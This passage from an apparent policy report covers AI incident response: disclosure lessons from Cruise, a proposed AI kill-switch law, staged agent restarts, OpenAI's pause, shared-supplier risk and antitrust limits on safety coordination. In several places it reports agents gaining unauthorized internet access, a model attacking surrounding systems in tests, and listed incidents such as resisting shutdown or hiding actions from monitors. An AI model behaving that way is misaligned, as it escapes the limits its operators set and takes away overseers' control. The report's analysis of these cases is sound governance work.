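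Before anything goes wrong, large developers also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the companies make these assessments themselves. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If those frameworks have the same gaps as California's, a developer could have another incident like the one in July without having to report it to any of the three states.

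### Cruise: what incomplete disclosure cost

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

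Cruise's early statements to the press blamed the other driver and said that its car had braked hard, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise kept giving reporters this incomplete account after it knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. In those meetings, staff played a video of the crash and let it "speak for itself" without describing what the car did after it stopped. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

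On October 24, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to federal and state authorities, including a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

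The penalties were trivial for a company of Cruise's size. It lost far more because regulators no longer trusted its account of its own cars. The losses had other causes too. The dragging exposed a real fault, Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for leaving the business. Even so, if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the dispute would have been about its software, which it could fix, and not also about its honesty.

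Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, but did not conclude that employees had intended to deceive regulators. That makes the case more useful to other companies, because many would be tempted to show a document and hope someone else asks about the worst part, even though few plan to lie. The incident leader should put the most damaging known fact in the first paragraph of every report and say it aloud in every meeting.

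### Orders to stop from the government

The government may also order a company to stop a system, as it did with Anthropic in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power to issue such orders. The act would cover only the largest providers of AI services and would exempt those that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

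The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require these companies to be able to do four things: stop running a model, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures that match the severity of the risk:

- slow the system down or limit its computing power;
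- disable one of its capabilities;
- suspend it or shut it down;
- move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Besides a loss of control, covered incidents include interference with a shutdown order, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

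Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take action proportionate to the danger, but only after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection.

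A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that violates an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum fine, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI system, the minimum for coverage, would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. The biggest developers might lose more than $20 million a day in income by obeying, so the damage to their reputation from defying the government may matter more to them than the fine.

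### The argument over who decides

Supporters of the bill argue that AI systems can do great harm on their own and "even resist human intervention" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). Emergency shutdown is also ordinary in other dangerous industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt work when conditions become hazardous. A developer may also wait too long to stop its model, because stopping loses it money while other people bear much of the harm if the model keeps running.

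California has moved toward the supporters' position. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to maintain a kill switch. On November 18, 2026, he released recommendations that, if enacted, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to have independently verified plans for carrying one out. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also recommends wider incident reporting and a state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

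In their *Washington Examiner* article, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen call such measures bad policy inspired by science fiction. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object more specifically, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), that it remains unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified".

The Kill Switch Act addresses the first part of that objection reasonably well, since it names the department and the officials it must consult. It addresses the second only partly, because an order could cover anything from one account to an entire system, and "proportionate" leaves officials wide discretion. The bill is weakest on the third part. Officials would have to determine that an incident had occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof, and its definition of losing control depends on what goal the developer intended. The department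 also couldn't act on a credible warning alone, because the bill requires that an incident has already occurred.

Officials might also lack a practical way to enforce an order if a company would not or could not comply. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine cutting off a data center's electricity as a last resort and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and legally. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events backup generators and batteries kept data centers running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who decides rather than on how to carry out the decision.

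The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. Hale (2026) reports the refusal in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes one argument against a national switch, that the most powerful systems will come from the United States anyway. This is a fair point about a switch that works in only one country, but it doesn't affect whether a British company should be able to turn off its own agents.

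The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and by early December Congress had passed neither it nor any rival bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar have introduced legislation that goes much further and would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that a federal AI Safety Institute should regulate reinforcement learning.

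Companies can prepare without knowing which bill will pass. A developer should decide who receives an order at night and how that person checks that it is genuine, because someone could easily use a forged order to take a competitor offline. The developer should also be able to cut off one customer, region or capability at a time, so that it can obey a narrow order without disrupting service for its other customers, which Anthropic could not do in June.

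### Deciding to restart

Pressure to restart a system begins as soon as it stops. Customers complain, the backlog grows, and the engineers may feel confident because they have found something to repair. The people who approve the restart therefore need evidence about the whole incident, including earlier warnings and any objections.

The system's owner can propose a restart, but somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the system should approve it. For a system on the board's list of severe risks, the oversight committee should approve it too. The approvers should see a short document covering what happened, why it happened, what has changed, which tests the system has passed, and what nobody yet knows. If the cause is still unknown, the system should restart with fewer permissions or stay off.

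An agent can pass many tests and still have a rare fault. If it goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks, it has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests (0.999^1,000). It takes about 3,000 tests without a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access in about one run in 23,500, and ruling out a problem that rare with the same confidence would take roughly 70,000 clean runs. Tests can also differ from real work in ways that the agent can detect or the testers overlook. A restart should therefore begin with limits that would keep the damage small if the fault returned.

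The retailer might bring back its purchasing agent like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft orders for buyers to send | Buyers check 500 drafts and find no repeat of the fault; the kill switch passes a drill |
| 2 | Place up to $5,000 of orders a day, which buyers review each evening | Two weeks without a forbidden action |
| 3 | Place all ordinary orders, up to $40,000 an hour | A month within its limits |
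| 4 | Everything it did before, except what it turned out not to need | A review after three months |

Five hundred clean drafts would rule out only a fault that affects more than about 0.6% of orders, so the second stage has a low limit. If the fault returns at any stage, the agent stops and the process starts over.

### OpenAI's pause and its conditions for resuming

OpenAI's restart in August was much more cautious than the one on July 7. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which research workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, but kept customer products running.

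Workloads had to meet new conditions before returning:

- stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model;
- network controls that still block unauthorized internet access if one workload or service fails;
- monitoring of training and evaluations in which capable models use tools.

The strictest requirements applied to Astra, a model that OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking abilities, and to other work involving cyberattacks. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which was sensible because that research could help it decide whether to resume the rest.

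According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned training run off until August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI had also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, but Astra never did. This is a large improvement in behavior closely related to the July break-in. However, the tests ran in a simulated environment that OpenAI designed, and a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures.

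OpenAI set the conditions for the restart, judged whether it had met them, and chose the date. In its two announcements, it did not name the person or group that approved the restart. Forlini noted in August that outsiders could hardly judge whether the new safeguards were adequate when OpenAI had not yet published its full account of the break-in. About three weeks after the large run resumed, another agent reached the internet from an OpenAI training environment, even though OpenAI had restarted slowly and published its conditions.

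No law required OpenAI to pause. It voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article adds that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. OpenAI is also rewriting its own framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports. New evidence can be a good reason to change such rules, but a company that changes them while a system is off may be weakening them to get it running again. The board can guard against this by approving the restart conditions before any incident and requiring its own consent, with written reasons, for any change made during one.

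## Failures that spread between companies

A company that sets strict conditions for restarting its own agents can still lose them because of a failure elsewhere. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards, or several companies, at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused such a failure because so many companies ran the same security tool.

AI increases companies' dependence on shared suppliers. Hundreds of companies may build agents on one developer's model and run them on one cloud provider's machines. If an update makes the model more likely to exceed its permissions, the problem may appear at all those companies in the same week. An attacker who finds a way to mislead one company's agent can try the same method on the others. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can correct every copy.

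### The arithmetic of a shared supplier

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k companies fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of 100. Adding this up from k = 10 gives the chance that ten or more fail in one year, which is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 depend on a single supplier that fails with the same 1% probability and takes them all down, the chance is 1 in 100. On average, one company fails per year in both cases.

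| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One supplier for all | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Four independent suppliers with 25 companies each | 1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| One supplier causes a tenth of each company's risk | About 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

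Splitting the companies among four suppliers makes it about four times as likely that ten or more fail together, because a failure at any one supplier can cause it, but the failure will almost certainly affect no more than 25 companies. In the last row, the companies share only a tenth of their risk, and ten or more are still about 13,000 times as likely to fail together as when they share none.

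No company could notice any of this in its own records, because its own risk is about 1% in every row. A company might even be right to prefer the shared supplier. If that supplier failed only once in 500 years, each customer would be five times as safe as before. But when it did fail, 100 companies would need the same engineers and the same spare computing power in the same week, and nobody pays an individual company to guard against that.

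### Agents that react to one another

Automated systems can also cause trouble together even when each works as its owner intended. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price climb past $23 million. Neither seller would have found the fault by testing only its own program.

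AI agents follow less rigid rules than those programs, so a loop between them is harder to predict. Agents can also cause trouble without interacting. Suppose a port closes, and the purchasing agents of 50 retailers, all built on the same model, pick the same alternative supplier and double their orders. Each order is sensible on its own, but the supplier runs out of stock within the hour. Fifty human buyers would probably have made more varied choices.

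Companies' fallback plans can also leave them depending on the same suppliers. Suppose four AI suppliers each carry a quarter of total demand and have room for 20% more than their usual load. If one fails, 25% of total demand needs a new supplier, but the other three can take on only 15% (3 × 25% × 20%). To take on all of it, each would need room for a third more than its usual load, and few suppliers want to pay for that many idle machines. If the customers all switch to the same supplier, its load doubles and it may fail too.

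### What financial authorities have found

Financial regulators have studied shared suppliers and herd behavior longer than most others have. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates their work across the G20 countries. In November 2024, it listed dependence on a few suppliers and "market correlations" (firms' trades moving together) among the ways AI could increase risk to the whole financial system (FSB, 2024).

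A year later, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was still trying to measure those risks. Its report *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) includes a case study on financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. The case study covers how critical the services are, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB said regulators were at an "early stage" and had too little data to track supplier dependence or correlated behavior properly.

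In a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the outside AI model providers that firms named. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that similar trading models could make them all sell at once in a crisis.

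Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf. The Bank was running simulations of AI risks and studying with foreign counterparts how AI agents might affect trading. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was more frustrated with the Treasury, which can place critical suppliers under direct supervision but had not yet named any. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a minister expected the first decisions before the end of the year.

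*Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Bank considered the financial system to be at increased risk from AI, but its main reasons were a possible stock market bubble, cybersecurity and AI companies' opaque debts. The authorities agree that shared AI suppliers are a danger, but they have yet to measure it, so a company may wait a long time for a regulator to tell it how concentrated its suppliers are.

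### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock markets have a tested way to stop everyone at once, and AI does not. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading in all stocks for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Every exchange stops together, so sellers can't move to another one.

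The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., as trading opened | Down 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Trading stopped and restarted in an orderly way, and the market never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The halts gave people fifteen minutes to think, but people may still want to sell after that, and prices fell further on three of the four days.

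A known limit can also make a panic worse. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices toward the limit, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (2001), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran laboratory markets and found that people traded earlier when a closure was possible, although prices strayed no further from the assets' real value. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), however, prices swing more as they near the limit and are more likely to hit it.

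China had the worst experience with trading halts. On January 4, 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits that day and again on January 7, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. Because the two limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The US halts of March 2020 are a weaker test of this magnet effect, because three of the four came within about five minutes of the opening and left little time for a rush.

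Copying this for AI would be difficult. A stock market has one public index and a few exchanges that can stop trading, but no index measures how badly the world's AI agents are behaving, and nobody could halt them all. Stopping every hospital's scheduling agent might also hurt many more people than stopping share trading for 15 minutes. And companies that expected a general halt might tell their agents to rush through pending payments, adding to the load at the worst moment.

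A single developer could still use the idea for the agents on its own service. It could slow all of them for a few minutes when blocked actions suddenly rise across many customers, and leave a wide gap between that step and a full shutdown. It should tell customers in advance what will happen to half-finished work.

### What one company can do alone

Having a second supplier helps a company more than it helps everyone else, because other companies may have chosen the same backup. Leaders may want to ask a backup supplier how much capacity it would guarantee if its largest competitor went down.

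Companies also need to limit how their agents deal with other companies' agents. The retailer could limit its purchasing agent to ten rounds of negotiation with a supplier's sales agent before a person takes over. It could also require a buyer's approval for any price more than 10% above the last one a person accepted. Either rule would have ended the textbook episode almost immediately.

Companies can also avoid all acting at the same time. When a service fails, an agent can wait for a random period before trying again, so that thousands of agents don't all retry in the same second. Where the supplier permits it, a company can update a few agents to a new model version first and the rest a week later. This relies on someone else adopting the version sooner, because no one learns how it behaves while everyone is waiting.

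### Sharing warnings

An incident at one company may be the only warning another company gets. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic went looking and found three break-ins of its own. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, Anthropic might have searched two months earlier. That warning would still have come too late to prevent Anthropic's first breach, which happened in April.

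A channel for such warnings already existed. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share. A company has reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, particularly when it would be telling competitors who might not disclose their own.

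Governments tried to strengthen the arrangement on November 9, 2026, when nine of them, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories and gives the text, which commits developers to building reliable ways to stop any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. That would cover internal evaluations like OpenAI's, which the American shutdown bill could leave out because it exempts testing.

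The wording on incidents is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and early signs of harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for a warning and name nobody to receive it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. That seems fair, although boards at the nine companies can now ask management to demonstrate the shutdown it has promised.

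Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House moves to set up an incident reporting hotline between the United States and China. A hotline may be more useful in an emergency than a long declaration, if officials on both sides have already decided when to use it.

### Anthropic's training delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed in the same essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

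Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, expect less from the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but suspects that the model's figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped either.

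Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, and estimates that keeping the wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

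Two or three days is a small gain if the aim was to slow the whole industry. The estimate doesn't measure whether the next model will be safer or its weights harder to steal, which were Anthropic's stated reasons for waiting. Six weeks of work could help with either. But a company that delays alone is the only one to lose ground, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Senior employees of several laboratories complained in a July statement of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a joint effort. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by pressing on.

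### The antitrust dispute

The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is an agreement, but agreements between competitors may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on September 12 that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.

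Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that slowing down would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By that standard, Anthropic's training delay is lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone.

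The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement, and an essay followed by some approving posts may not count as one. But their broader point is harder to dismiss. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, and the court answered that only Congress could decide that competition was unsafe. A court could reject an agreement between AI companies to release models more slowly for the same reason, even if their concern was sincere.

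Some in government share this suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration has called the request "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By contrast, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate security work. Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

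Many specialists think AI companies can do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One panelist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

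In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. That guidance is a good precedent for AI, because a warning that an agent has escaped, with the addresses it used and the time it was active, is much the same kind of information. The warning doesn't include prices, customers or release dates, and executives shouldn't let fear of a lawsuit delay it. An agreement on when to train or release the next model is far riskier under antitrust law, and companies that want one should ask the government to set the limit.
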